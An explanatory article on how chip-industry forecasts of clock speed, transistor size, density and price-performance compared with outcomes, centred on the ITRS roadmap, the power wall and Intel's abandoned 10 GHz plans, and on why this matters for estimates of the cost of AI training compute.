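# Forecasts of AI hardware price-performance and how past roadmaps fared

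## What does a hardware forecast predict, and how is it scored?

A hardware forecast is a statement of how fast, small or cheap computing hardware will be by a given date. The chip industry has relied on such forecasts since the 1960s, because a new manufacturing technique can take a decade or more to get from the first research paper to the factory, and many companies have to be ready for it in the same year. More recently, people estimating when artificial intelligence will reach some level of ability have come to depend on them too. Training a large AI model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, and the date when somebody can afford a given amount depends on how quickly arithmetic gets cheaper. Many of the forecast dates have now passed, so anyone can compare the forecasts with the outcomes. A fair comparison is difficult, mostly because many of the published numbers were not purely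 predictions.

### Units and doubling times

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers stored in the computer's version of scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine does per second. A FLOP/s figure means little unless the number format is given, because an AI chip processes 16-bit numbers many times faster than 64-bit ones. Manufacturers tend to quote a peak rate that real programs don't reach.

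Price-performance is computing performance per dollar. A chip that does 100 trillion FLOP/s and costs $10,000 gives 10 billion FLOP/s per dollar. The figure depends on whether the price is for the chip alone, a whole server or an hour's rental. An owner who runs that chip continuously at full speed for three years, about 95 million seconds, gets roughly 10^18 FLOP for each dollar of the purchase price, not counting electricity. A forecaster needs this total FLOP per dollar to estimate the cost of a training run.

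Improvement in computing compounds, so forecasters usually state it as a doubling time, the number of years a quantity takes to double. If the doubling time is T years, the annual growth rate is g = 2^(1/T) − 1, and the quantity grows by a factor of 2^(n/T) over n years. A growth rate of g converts back to a doubling time of T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g). If price-performance doubles every T years, the price of a fixed amount of computing halves every T years.

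| Doubling time of price-performance | Annual growth | Annual fall in the price of computing | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 years | 50% | 33% | 59 times |
| 2.5 years | 32% | 24% | 16 times |
| 3.5 years | 22% | 18% | 7 times |

If performance per dollar grows 50% a year, the price of a given level of performance falls 33% a year, not 50%, and the two figures are easy to confuse when comparing sources. Errors in the growth rate also compound. A forecast that assumes performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years, when it actually doubles every 3.5, will be too high by a factor of about eight after a decade.

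### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

Moore's law began as a claim about cost. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) observed that packing more components onto a chip makes each one cheaper, up to the point where defects ruin too many chips. The number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component was about 50 in 1965 and had been doubling every year. Moore extrapolated this trend to 65,000 components in 1975, and separately forecast that a component would cost a tenth as much by 1970, which is a halving time of 1.5 years. *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975) divided the roughly 65,000-fold increase in components per chip since 1959 into three factors: 20 from larger chips, 32 from finer lines, and the remaining 100 or so from cleverer circuits and devices. He expected only another factor of four from cleverer design, so he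 predicted that the pace would slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade. Most engineers today mean this two-year version when they refer to Moore's law. Moore told the Scientific American editor Gibbs, in the interview *Gordon E. Moore*, that the popular figure of 18 months was not his.

Moore's law is about the number of transistors on a chip, while Dennard scaling is about how fast they can run without overheating. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, showed that dividing a transistor's dimensions and voltages by the same factor κ, and raising the concentration of doping atoms in the silicon by κ, gives a smaller device with the same internal electric field. Kogge (2018), in the lecture slides *Introduction to CMOS VLSI Design*, works through the consequences. Capacitance C and voltage V each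 fall to 1/κ, and the clock frequency f can rise by κ. Switching power is proportional to C × V² × f, so it falls to 1/κ². The circuit's area also falls to 1/κ², so power per unit of area stays constant. With κ = 1.4, a chip of the same size holds twice the transistors, runs them 40% faster and gives off no more heat. These gains depend on lowering the voltage. If voltage stays constant while the clock frequency keeps rising, power density grows as κ². According to Kogge, voltage stopped falling in about 2004. Dennard and colleagues had already warned in 1974 that the voltage swing needed to turn a transistor properly off does not shrink with the transistor, and the industry's forecasts of clock speed went badly wrong because of this.

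### Who makes forecasts

Published hardware forecasts come from four kinds of places, and the people behind them have different reasons to care about being right.

An industry roadmap is a joint document in which competitors and their suppliers set out what the whole field will need each year. A vendor roadmap is one company's dated plan for its own products. The company controls much of the outcome, but it also wants to impress customers and investors. A trend extrapolation extends a line through past data. Moore did this in 1965 with five data points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. The simplest kind is a time trend, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, while an experience curve ties the fall to cumulative production.

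The remaining kind of hardware forecast is an assumption inside a model that forecasts AI. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model, usually called Bio Anchors, estimates when enough computation to train transformative AI becomes affordable, so it has to assume a rate at which computing gets cheaper. A wrong rate is easy to overlook because readers remember the date for AI, and few go back to check the price of chips.

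### How the chip industry wrote its roadmap

The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS) was the industry's joint roadmap until its last edition in 2015. It grew out of a national roadmap that the US Semiconductor Industry Association began in 1992. The association's counterparts in Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan joined in 1998, and the first international edition came out in 1999. After that, the participants rewrote the document in odd years and corrected its tables in even ones. The engineers' association IEEE now publishes a successor, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS).

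Working groups wrote the roadmap, each covering one technical area, such as lithography (printing circuit patterns onto silicon), wiring, packaging or testing. In *2001 Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors*, Allan, Edenfeld, Joyner and colleagues (2002) count 839 volunteers in 12 groups for the 2001 edition, drawn from chip makers, equipment and materials suppliers, government laboratories and universities. A central committee with two to four members from each region coordinated the groups and issued a common set of top-level numbers. Each group built its own tables around those numbers, with a row for each parameter and a column for each year, up to 15 years ahead.

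Specialists negotiated much of the roadmap's content. *The ITRS Design Technology and System Drivers Roadmap* (Kahng, 2013), written by a co-chair of the chip design group, describes the lithography group asking how much variability designers could tolerate, and the device group asking which compromise between leakage and drive current would suit mobile chips. The answers are requirements, which describe what one part of the industry needs from another rather than what anyone expects to happen.

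The tables used colour to show confidence. White meant that a manufacturable solution existed and engineers were optimising it. Yellow meant that they knew a solution but had to develop it further. A marking added in 2003 covered workarounds good enough to start production. Red meant that nobody knew a manufacturable solution, and the industry called this region the "red brick wall". According to an early ITRS executive summary, the red areas began within five years in most cases, so a large part of a 15-year table could be red.

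The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2003 Edition Executive Summary* (2003) states that red numbers are warnings and that reading them as targets would be "a serious mistake". It also acknowledges that red covers two different situations, and a reader cannot tell from the color which one applies. In some cases, the experts agreed that the industry would eventually reach the value, perhaps late. In others, they agreed that it never would, because progress would end or a workaround would make the value irrelevant.

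### Targets and forecasts

The ITRS editors were not consistent about whether it was a forecast. The foreword of the 2003 edition describes the roadmap as a document that "predicts the main trends" for 15 years ahead. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2009 Edition Executive Summary* (2009) describes it as "not so much a forecasting exercise" as a guide to where research should go. The working groups assumed that the cost per function on a chip would keep falling at its historical rate, about 25% to 29% a year (a halving time of 2.4 to 2.0 years), and asked what the industry would have to develop to make that happen.

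The transistor costs forecast in the 2001 edition look much more like the historical trend extended than like independent estimates for each year. In the table that Allan and colleagues reproduce, the cost of a transistor in a desktop processor falls from 107 microcents in 2001 to 0.59 in 2016, or 29% a year, and the rate barely changes over the period. Yet they expect the number of transistors on a processor to double only every three years after 2001. For both to hold, the cost of making a whole chip would have had to halve every six years, while Allan and colleagues report that factories kept getting more expensive.

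Kahng gives more direct evidence. In 2007 the design group cut its assumed growth in processor clock speed to 8% a year. The group knew that clock speeds in real products were already flattening, but it kept the 8% partly because its members felt that a model with no growth would stall work on devices and circuits that other kinds of chip needed.

A roadmap is awkward to score as a forecast because its targets can bring about their own fulfilment. Equipment suppliers have to deliver trial tools two to three years before production starts, and a shared date lets them commit money knowing that everyone else is working towards the same year. Firms that fall behind then lose out to competitors. Mollick (2006), in *Establishing Moore's Law*, gives the example of the 64-kilobit memory chip around 1980. American firms were late because they tried to introduce techniques meant for the following generation.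 In earlier years the whole generation of chips would have come late, but this time Japanese firms, which had improved their existing designs, reached the market almost two years sooner and took it. Moore told Gibbs that his law had become "a self-fulfilling prophecy". So a roadmap that came true is weaker evidence of foresight than it looks, and its success may not carry over to a quantity that no industry is organised to deliver.

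A missed target isn't quite a failed prediction. If its cell was red, the roadmap had marked it as having no known solution. The miss still matters to the many people who used the number as a forecast. The 2009 editors allowed that readers could reasonably base forecasts on targets with a known solution or acceptable workaround. A workable rule, then, is to score the white and yellow cells as forecasts and report the red ones separately.

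Revisions also make forecasts harder to score. Mollick argues that Moore's law looks so accurate because people kept replacing it with a new version whenever the industry changed. The ITRS changed its tables every year. A fair score has to judge each edition by the quantity and date it gave when it was published.

### Three measures of error

Slip is the number of years between the date forecast for an event and the date it happened, positive when the event came late. It suits milestones but requires a strict definition of the event. In the 2009 ITRS, "production" begins when one company has qualified both a process and a product, and a second company follows, typically within three months. The first conference paper on a new device can come 12 years before that, so a loose definition can create or hide a slip. If the event still hasn't happened, the slip to date is only a minimum.

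The ratio of forecast to outcome is the predicted value for a given year divided by the actual value for that year, so a forecast of 40 against an outcome of 20 gives a ratio of 2. A ratio above 1 means that the forecaster was too optimistic about performance or too pessimistic about cost. Ratios need to be reported with the forecast's horizon, because an error of about 26% a year leads to a factor-of-two miss after three years, but less than 5% a year leads to the same miss after 15.

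The error in growth rate is the forecast annual growth rate minus the actual one, in percentage points. It is the natural measure for models of AI progress because they take a growth rate as input.

A forecast can do well on one measure and badly on another. Moore's 1975 revision got the new growth rate right but the component counts too high. He expected yearly doubling to give way to two-year doubling by about 1980. According to Mollick, the slowdown came almost at once, because a type of memory chip that Moore was counting on proved too sensitive to background radiation. In the extreme case, where the forecast had yearly doubling lasting the full five years but two-year doubling began immediately, the forecast for 1980 would have been 5.7 times the actual count. Actual counts would then have stayed five years behind the forecast, even though both were growing at the same rate.

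A forecast can also be right about performance but wrong about price-performance. Suppose a chip does 10 trillion FLOP/s and costs $1,000, and a forecaster expects a chip with 40 trillion FLOP/s at the same price in five years. The chip arrives on time and at that speed, but costs $2,000. The performance forecast has a slip of zero and a ratio of 1. For price-performance, the forecaster expected 40 billion FLOP/s per dollar and the chip delivers 20 billion, a ratio of 2. Price-performance grew 15% a year instead of 32%, an error of 17 points, and if it continues at that pace it will reach the forecast value five years late. Anyone who used the forecast to estimate when a training run would become affordable would then be five years too early.

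## Why did the ITRS expect processors far above 5 GHz?

A processor's circuits advance one step on each tick of its clock, so for decades the simplest way to make a program run faster was to speed up the clock. Clock speeds doubled about every two years through the 1990s. The 2001 ITRS projected that they would keep rising for another 15 years, but more slowly. Its *Executive Summary* (2001) lists clock speeds of 1.684 GHz for 2001, 5.173 GHz for 2005, 6.739 GHz for 2007 and 28.751 GHz for 2016.

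| Year | 2001 ITRS (GHz) | Top clock of Intel's leading desktop processor (GHz) | Forecast divided by outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1.68 | 2.0 | 0.84 |
| 2003 | 3.09 | 3.2 | 0.97 |
| 2004 | 3.99 | 3.8 | 1.05 |
| 2005 | 5.17 | 3.8 | 1.36 |
| 2007 | 6.74 | 3.0 | 2.25 |
| 2016 | 28.75 | 4.2 (short bursts) | 6.8 |

The ITRS clock forecast was very good for three years before it diverged from actual speeds, and supercomputers show the same pattern. *Moore's Law and Dennard Scaling*, a set of lecture slides by Gropp, reproduces a report that compares successive ITRS projections with the highest clock speed among the world's top ten supercomputers. The two agree reasonably well through 2004 and then diverge.

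How late the roadmap's speeds arrived depends on which products count. IBM sold a 5.2 GHz mainframe processor in 2010, five years after the roadmap's date for that speed. Desktop processors didn't exceed 5.2 GHz until 2020, and then only in short bursts on one or two cores. The roadmap's forecast of 6.7 GHz for 2007 still hadn't been met in 2024, when Intel's fastest desktop chip peaked at 6.2 GHz.

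### How the design group calculated the clock

A signal has to pass through a chain of logic gates and settle within one clock cycle. The clock frequency is therefore 1 / (N × d), where d is the delay of one gate and N is the number of gate delays in a cycle. The chip design group set d to the delay of a standard gate, an inverter driving four copies of itself. That delay is about 14 times a transistor's intrinsic delay, the time its current takes to move the charge needed to switch another transistor.

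*ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002) lists the transistor delays that the roadmap assumed, and they reproduce its clock table almost exactly. For 2001, the transistor delay was 1.63 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), a gate delay was 14 transistor delays, and a cycle held 26 gate delays. A cycle therefore took 14 × 1.63 × 26 = 593 picoseconds, which is 1.69 GHz. For 2007, the roadmap assumed a transistor delay of 0.66 picoseconds and 16 gate delays per cycle, which give 148 picoseconds, or 6.8 GHz. The fourfold rise in clock speed thus came from making transistors 2.5 times as fast and cutting the number of gate delays per cycle by a factor of 1.6.

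The ITRS expected faster transistors and fewer logic gates per cycle because both trends were already under way. Transistors had been getting about 17% faster each year as their gates became shorter and the insulation under the gates thinner. According to Kahng's slides, the device specialists took that rate as their goal and then worked out what sort of transistor would meet it. The number of logic gates per cycle had been falling because designers were pipelining processors, splitting the work of each instruction into more and shorter stages, as on an assembly line. The ITRS's *System Drivers* (2001) lists 32 gate delays per cycle in the 180 nm generation and 26 at 130 nm.

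The design group knew that pipelining could shorten the clock cycle only so far. A clock pulse cannot form properly in fewer than six to eight gate delays, and the storage circuits between stages add one to three more. A processor also has to fetch data from its nearest memory and add two 64-bit numbers, which made 14 to 16 gate delays the practical minimum. The group therefore held the cycle at 16 gate delays from the 90 nm generation onwards, so its forecast clock speeds rose only as fast as transistor speeds.

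The 2001 edition did not project that clock speeds would grow 41% a year, as some later accounts claim. Its table implies growth of 26% a year to 2007 and 17.5% a year from 2007 to 2016. On a slide in his 2002 lecture, Kahng labels 41% a year, a doubling every two years, as the historical trend. The new model on that slide doubles about every three years until 2010, or 26% a year. Kahng's 2013 paper gives a rate of 17%, which is the growth of transistor speed alone, the only source of growth left once the cycle stopped getting shorter.

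Earlier roadmaps forecast lower clock speeds partly because they included the long time signals take to cross a chip in each clock cycle. Rusu (2001), a set of Intel slides, reproduces an industry roadmap row for "across-chip" clock speed that reaches only 2.0 GHz in 2004 and 2.66 GHz in 2008. The 2001 ITRS model omitted this delay because designers had begun to pipeline long connections too. That change was technically sound, and the old row was too low for 2004. But by 2008 the old row was closer to the speed of ordinary processors than the new forecast was, for a reason unrelated to wire delay.

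### The power wall

Dennard scaling limited switching power by lowering the supply voltage V in every generation. Switching power is C × V² × f, times the fraction of the circuit that switches in a typical cycle, where C is capacitance and f is clock frequency.

A transistor turns on when the voltage on its gate passes a threshold, and its speed depends on how far the supply voltage exceeds that threshold. To lower the supply voltage without slowing the transistor, engineers also have to lower the threshold. But a transistor still leaks some current below its threshold, and at room temperature this leakage grows about tenfold for every 60 to 100 millivolts taken off the threshold. Temperature sets the lower end of that range, so making the transistor smaller does not reduce it.

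The 2001 roadmap included this tradeoff. In the table Kahng shows, the threshold of a high-performance transistor falls from 0.19 volts in 2001 to 0.05 in 2007, and leakage per unit of transistor width rises a hundredfold. By 2007, the same chip area would also hold about twice the total transistor width. Even after allowing for the lower supply voltage, a chip that leaked 1 watt in 2001 would have leaked more than 100 watts in 2007, in a package with a total allowance of 190 watts. Manufacturers instead kept the threshold up, which kept the supply voltage at around a volt, so the V² term stopped falling.

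The roadmap's figures show how much this mattered. Its high-performance processor of 2001 runs at 1.1 volts and 1.68 GHz and can use up to 130 watts. Suppose all of that power goes to switching transistors. By 2007 features are half as wide, so the same area holds four times as many transistors. Each has half the capacitance, so total capacitance doubles. If the same fraction of the chip keeps switching, power in 2007 depends on voltage and clock speed as follows.

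| Case in 2007 | Supply voltage | Clock | Switching power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal Dennard scaling | 0.55 V | 3.4 GHz | 130 W |
| The roadmap's voltage and clock | 0.7 V | 6.7 GHz | 420 W |
| The roadmap's clock, voltage stuck at its 2001 level | 1.1 V | 6.7 GHz | 1,040 W |

Since the roadmap kept the chip's area constant, the chip in the last row would also give off eight times the heat from each square centimetre. With the voltage still at 1.1 volts, a 190-watt limit would hold this chip to 1.2 GHz, slower than in 2001. Real chips ran faster than that because designers used much of the extra area for on-chip memory, most of which is idle at any moment, and shut off blocks that were not in use.

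Raising the voltage to reach an advertised speed increased power use quadratically, as Naffziger (2006) points out in slides on processor design. He also shows how uneven transistors had become. Across chips whose top speeds differed by a factor of 1.25, leakage current differed by a factor of more than three. The slowest gates on a chip limit its clock speed, while the smallest account for most of its leakage, so the same chip could be both slow and leaky.

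### The corrections

The first revision raised a clock-speed forecast that was already too high. In the ITRS's *System Drivers* (2003), the design group cut the minimum clock cycle from 16 gate delays to 12 because newer circuits suggested that 10 to 12 was achievable. With the 2001 transistor delays, that change alone would raise the forecast for 2007 from 6.8 to 9 GHz.

At the same time, the group lowered its estimate of the coming power problem. In 2001 it calculated that processors built with existing techniques would exceed the power limits of their packages more than 20-fold by the end of the roadmap. In 2003 the figure was nearly fourfold. Most of this drop probably came from a more generous assumption about cooling. The 2001 edition put the limit of affordable packaging at 50 watts per square centimetre by the end of the roadmap, and the 2003 edition put it at 200.

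The ITRS's *System Drivers* (2005) kept the 12 gate delays and the nearly fourfold excess, although desktop clock speeds had stopped rising by then. Even the 2006 projection, in the comparison that Gropp reproduces, has clock speeds growing almost 18% a year and reaching 20 GHz by 2012.

In 2007 the ITRS design group cut its forecast growth in clock speed to 8% a year. According to Kahng, it did so because it accepted that the market would not tolerate more than about 130 watts per chip. The ITRS's *System Drivers* (2011) describes the same reset as a starting point of 4.7 GHz in 2007 and growth of at most 1.25 times per generation. At three years to a generation, that is 7.7% a year, which matches Kahng's figure after rounding. The starting point was realistic for the fastest chips, since IBM launched a 4.7 GHz server processor in 2007, but it was more than 50% above the clock speed of any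 chip in Intel's leading desktop line.

In the model, even 8% annual growth in clock speed kept power flat only if the share of the chip switching in each cycle fell by 5% a year through better design, an adjustment that Kahng himself calls "magic". Growth of 8% a year from 4.7 GHz gives 6.9 GHz in 2012, which was again too high. Projections from 2012 on used 4.3% a year, and Kahng expected about 4% for the 2013 edition. The roadmap took more than a decade to lower its growth rate from 26% to 4%, and the published numbers rose for the first half of that time.

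### Intel's 10 GHz

Intel's public forecasts were higher than the roadmap's. In December 2000, when it announced an experimental transistor, the company said it would be able to build 10 GHz processors within five to ten years. In June 2001, when it announced a smaller transistor, it spoke of speeds approaching 20 GHz in about 2007, three times the ITRS figure for that year. Outside Intel, the book chapter *Clocking Multi-GHz Systems*, written when the fastest processors ran just above 3 GHz, extended the same trend and forecast 10 GHz in about five years.

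Intel had designed its main product around this belief. The Pentium 4, launched in late 2000, had a 20-stage pipeline, about twice as long as its predecessor's, and a redesign in early 2004 stretched it to 31 stages. These longer pipelines reduced the gate delays per cycle, as the ITRS model assumed. The 2004 version ran hot and was barely faster. In May 2004 Intel cancelled the planned successor, and in October it gave up on a 4 GHz Pentium 4 it had already announced. Its first dual-core desktop chips went on sale in 2005. The Core 2 design of 2006 went back to a short pipeline of 14 stages and ran at up to 2.93 GHz, yet it outperformed the 3.8 GHz Pentium 4 because it did more work per cycle.

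### Was the miss foreseeable?

The forecasters anticipated most of this. The 1999 roadmap warned of a "100 nm wall" that could block further scaling by 2005. The 2001 edition moved that date up to 2003 and stated that affordable packaging could not support the historical trends in voltage and frequency. Kahng's 2002 slides have the headings "Power knob running out" and "Speed knob running out", and call for a 25-fold improvement in power management by 2016. Intel executive Patrick Gelsinger told a chip conference in February 2001 that on existing trends processors would soon match the power density of a nuclear reactor.

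The clock table did not reflect any of this. The 2001 edition lists three reasons why clocks could no longer double in every generation, all concerning pulses and pipelines. Its power warning is in a separate passage and does not change the numbers. The 2003 edition added thermal limits to the list, but only as an argument against very deep pipelines. Until 2007 the design group calculated how fast the transistors would allow a processor to run, without considering whether it could be cooled.

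In the example above, the roadmap's own voltage and clock speed for 2007 imply a power draw of 420 watts, but its power limit was 190. Slowing the clock to fit that limit gives 3.0 GHz, the speed of Intel's leading desktop chip that year. The match is partly luck, because actual voltages stayed above 0.7 volts and designers found other savings. Still, a reader in 2001 could have calculated from the published tables that 6.7 GHz would require a large power saving that nobody had yet identified.

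It was harder to foresee whether anyone would find a way to contain the leakage. The industry had overcome several supposed limits before, and it was working on new insulating materials and transistor shapes that might have worked. Forecasting in 2001 that clock speeds would stop at 4 GHz would have meant going against a 20-year record.

The usual defence is that these numbers were deliberately optimistic targets. The 2001 *Executive Summary* provides good support for this, explaining that the top-level tables set a "top-down business incentive" to balance the working groups' tendency to be conservative.

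That defence is only partly convincing, because the same document describes the tables as "current best estimates" of when each technology would arrive. Other people read them that way too. *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic*, a chart for one of Ray Kurzweil's books, takes all its points from 2001 to 2016 from an ITRS clock table. The target also caused problems inside the industry. The 2001 edition acknowledges that device specialists had been treating past clock trends as requirements for future transistors, which led to leaky designs. Kahng reports that when the design group lowered the clock target in 2007, the device specialists could relax their own target from 17% to 13% a year, which made leakage easier to manage. They later found that even 13% was incompatible with the leakage limits.

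The device targets had to come down too, so the report that Gropp reproduces is too generous to the transistor forecast. It says the old projections were right about transistors and wrong only about the constraints on whole processors, which lost roughly a factor of ten in clock speed as a result. That is fair if it refers to how fast a transistor could switch if heat were not a limit.

### What took over from clock speed

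The 2001 roadmap was much better at predicting the shift to multicore processors that came next. Its model processor had several cores from the 130 nm generation on, with the number doubling each generation, and it predicted that chip makers would advertise throughput instead of frequency. A footnote explains that two cores at half the frequency and half the voltage do the same total work as one core at full speed, using a quarter of the switching power. This saving depends on lowering the voltage, so it too shrank once voltages stopped falling between generations, but a modest cut in clock speed still allowed some voltage reduction.

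Chip area also favored adding cores over making each core more elaborate. By a rule of thumb called Pollack's rule, a more elaborate core takes up two to three times the area of the old one but delivers only 1.4 to 1.6 times the performance. Two copies of the old core deliver up to twice the performance in twice the area if the software can keep both busy, which it often can't. The 2011 edition lists power and the difficulty of exploiting parallelism as limits on the number of cores, and it reduced the expected growth in that number from a doubling per generation to a doubling every four years.

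The other route was specialised hardware. A general-purpose processor spends much of its energy fetching and scheduling instructions, and the 2001 edition estimated that circuits wired for a single task could be up to 10,000 times as energy-efficient. For network equipment, the 2011 edition expected clock speeds to rise 5% a year and the number of cores 40% a year, with accelerators alongside the cores. AI chips took specialisation much further. Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022, runs at under 2 GHz, close to the clock speed of a Pentium 4 from 2001, but performs about 540,000 floating-point operations per cycle at 16-bit precision. Almost all the growth in FLOP/s has come from fitting more arithmetic units onto the chip and using smaller number formats, so it depends on how many transistors manufacturers can fit into a given area and at what cost.

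## Did the ITRS and IRDS do better on transistor size and density?

The ITRS working groups forecast the spacing of components on a chip much better than they forecast clock speed. In 2001 they set a 2016 target of 22 nm for their main measure of spacing, and 2016 processors came within 20% of it. But they were far too optimistic about how short transistor gates would become, and their more recent forecasts of spacing and density have been less accurate.

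### Half-pitch, gate length and node names

The tightest wiring on a chip is a row of parallel lines. The pitch is the distance from the start of one line to the start of the next, and the half-pitch is half of that, or about the width of one line. Half-pitch limits how closely components can be packed, so cutting it by 30% makes room for twice as many transistors in the same area.

Gate length is the distance that current travels under a transistor's gate, and it mainly affects speed and leakage. It can be much smaller than the half-pitch because manufacturers print the gate as a thin line and then etch it thinner. In the ITRS tables for 2001, a processor has a half-pitch of 150 nm and a gate length of 65 nm.

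A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing. Node names once matched the gate length, according to SemiWiki. By 2001 the ITRS was naming nodes after the half-pitch of DRAM, the standard type of computer memory, because DRAM had the tightest wiring. The number in each name was about 0.7 times the previous one. Chip makers kept naming their processes this way after the actual dimensions stopped following the sequence. Intel's "22 nm" process of 2012, for example, had a half-pitch of 40 nm and a gate length of 26 nm.

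The roadmap eventually gave up on the node names. *More Moore*, a set of slides by Badaroglu (2015), introduces labels such as P70M52, for a gate pitch of 70 nm and a metal pitch of 52 nm. EDACafe (2020) quotes a complaint from the IRDS that the "5 nm" chips of 2020 had a metal pitch of 36 nm and therefore belonged to the 18 nm node. Those figures were too pessimistic, since the 5 nm process of TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, has a metal pitch of 28 to 30 nm, which would make it a 14 or 15 nm node.

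### How the 2001 targets fared

The table compares the 2001 targets with Intel's most advanced process in each year, using the tightest metal layer for half-pitch.

| Year | Half-pitch, forecast (nm) | Half-pitch, actual (nm) | Gate length, forecast (nm) | Gate length, actual (nm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 45 | 56 | 18 | 30 |
| 2013 | 32 | 40 | 13 | 26 |
| 2016 | 22 | 26 | 9 | 20 |

TSMC reached the forecast half-pitches about a year later than forecast, with 45 nm in late 2011, 32 nm in 2014 and 22 nm in 2017. DRAM, which defined the node, was slightly ahead of the forecast, since Samsung was making it at about 18 nm in 2016.

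Density forecasts were also fairly accurate, depending on the kind of chip. The 2001 edition forecast 28.5 million transistors per square millimetre in 2016, both for high-performance processors and for chips that software lays out automatically. For the second kind, it forecast a maximum of 16.3 billion transistors on 572 mm². Nvidia's P100, a graphics chip from 2016, had 15 billion on 610 mm², according to *Looking to the Future* (2024). That is about 25 million per square millimetre, so the forecast was 14% too high.

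Server processors were less dense. Intel's largest Xeon of early 2016 had 7.2 billion transistors on 456 mm², or 16 million per square millimetre, so the forecast density was 1.8 times the actual one. The roadmap's figure was already too high in 2001, when its model processor had 0.89 million transistors per square millimetre and IBM's Power4, a large server chip, had about 0.42 million. From those starting points, density was forecast to grow 32-fold and actually grew about 38-fold.

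The forecasts for memory chips were more clearly wrong. The 2001 edition forecast that 64-gigabit DRAM chips would be in production in 2016, when the usual capacity was 8 gigabits. It assumed that the area of a memory cell would fall from eight times the square of the half-pitch to four times, but manufacturers stopped at six. They also made physically much smaller chips than it expected.

The gate-length forecast failed at the same time as the clock-speed forecast. The 2001 roadmap's target for 2005 was 32 nm, and Intel's 65 nm process of that year had 35 nm gates. Over the next five years Intel halved its gate pitch from 220 to 112.5 nm but shortened the gate only to 30 nm. It didn't sell chips with 18 nm gates, the target for 2010, until its 10 nm process in about 2019. In a very short transistor, the gate loses control of the current, which leaks through even when the transistor is off.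 The roadmap's gate-length targets were set to keep transistor speed rising 17% a year.

### Getting past the red brick wall

The 2001 ITRS moved the "red brick wall", the point where known solutions ran out, from 2005 to 2003 because progress had been faster than expected. The unsolved problems were tied to the 100 nm generation. Semiconductor Digest reports that the industry had reached 130 nm a year early and now planned 100 nm for 2003.

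One obstacle to shrinking transistors was the insulating layer under the gate. The shorter the transistor, the more strongly the gate must act on the channel, the strip of silicon that carries the current. For decades engineers achieved this by thinning the layer of silicon dioxide between the gate and the channel, but electrons tunnel through the layer when it is thinner than about 2 nm. Three changes got the industry past this limit.

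Intel introduced strained silicon in 2003. In p-type transistors, silicon-germanium grown at both ends of the channel compresses the silicon crystal, while in n-type transistors a film under tension stretches it. Both let charge move more easily, so the transistor carries more current without a shorter gate or a thinner insulator.

High-k metal gates followed in late 2007. A gate's control over the channel depends on its capacitance per unit of area, which is proportional to the insulator's dielectric constant, κ, divided by its thickness. Silicon dioxide has a κ of 3.9 and hafnium oxide about 20, so 5 nm of hafnium oxide gives about the same capacitance as 1 nm of silicon dioxide and leaks far less. Intel also replaced the silicon gate electrode with metal, because silicon forms a layer without free charge next to the insulator, which lowers the capacitance.

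The FinFET changed the transistor's shape. Its channel is a thin upright fin with the gate on three sides, so the gate can shut off the current more completely. Intel began selling chips with FinFETs in 2012.

The 2001 roadmap named two of these three solutions. It predicted that low-power chips would need high-k insulators by about 2005, and Kahng expected high-performance chips to follow in 2007 or later. Kahng's date was right, but the order was wrong. Phone processors didn't get high-k insulators until 2012, more than four years after Intel's desktop and server chips. FinFETs, which the 2001 roadmap predicted for about 2007, came five years late.

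So the roadmap was too pessimistic about whether scaling would continue, and not for the first time. *Looking to the Future* shows that the original American roadmap, published in 1993, projected 100 nm technology for 2007, by which time DRAM makers were already below 70 nm. But the wall was a warning, and part of it was never overcome. Manufacturers kept increasing density while leaving gates much longer than planned, the kind of workaround that the roadmap's editors had allowed for.

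### The 2013 recalibration

The ITRS design group estimated density from the metal half-pitch, F. It took the area of a basic circuit to be A × F², where A is a constant that depends on the layout. Chan, Kahng and colleagues derive A for a four-transistor logic gate built from FinFETs in *The ITRS MPU and SOC System Drivers*. The logic gate is three gate pitches wide and nine metal pitches high, and a gate pitch is 1.5 metal pitches, so its area is 3 × 1.5 × 9 = 40.5 squared metal pitches. A metal pitch is 2F, so the area is 162F² and A is 162.

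Until 2013 the group had relied on published chip sizes and photographs to check such figures. For the 2013 edition it got access to teardown reports from Chipworks, a company that takes chips apart and measures them. These lowered A slightly, to 155, but revealed two much larger errors. The half-pitch in 2013 was 40 nm, not the 27 nm in the 2011 edition, so a circuit with the same layout took up 2.2 times the area. Density had also been rising by a factor of 1.6 per node since 2008, instead of 2. After three nodes, that difference alone makes a density forecast almost double the true figure. Chan and colleagues blame limits on what lithography could print, and the extra margins that designers added for reliability and variation between transistors.

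The 2001 edition forecast 32 nm for 2013. Annual revisions made that forecast worse, so the 2011 edition was further off two years ahead than the 2001 edition had been 12 years ahead.

With the corrected figures, the model's chips would have far exceeded their fixed area. To keep the area constant, the group added a factor called "design-based equivalent scaling", which assumed that better design would shrink circuits by 7% a year until 2019. Much like the power saving that Kahng called "magic" in the clock-speed model, this was the amount needed to restore the historical trend, and nobody had measured such an improvement.

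### The last ITRS and its successor

*More Moore* (2015), the transistor chapter in the last edition of the ITRS, set a goal of halving circuit area every two to three years. It projected that FinFETs would last until the end of 2020. Manufacturers would then move to gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate surrounds the channel, and possibly to vertical ones. Gate length would fall below 10 nm between 2023 and 2030. The final step would be monolithic 3D, in which one layer of transistors is built directly on top of another.

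Samsung introduced gate-all-around transistors in 2022, and TSMC and Intel followed in 2025. No company yet mass-produces logic chips with stacked layers of transistors. The Tom's Hardware article *imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* reports that imec, a Belgian research centre, expects today's gate-all-around designs to last about seven more years. In flash memory, however, stacking advanced earlier than forecast. The 2015 roadmap listed chips with more than 100 layers among the challenges for 2023 to 2030, but manufacturers were selling them by 2019.

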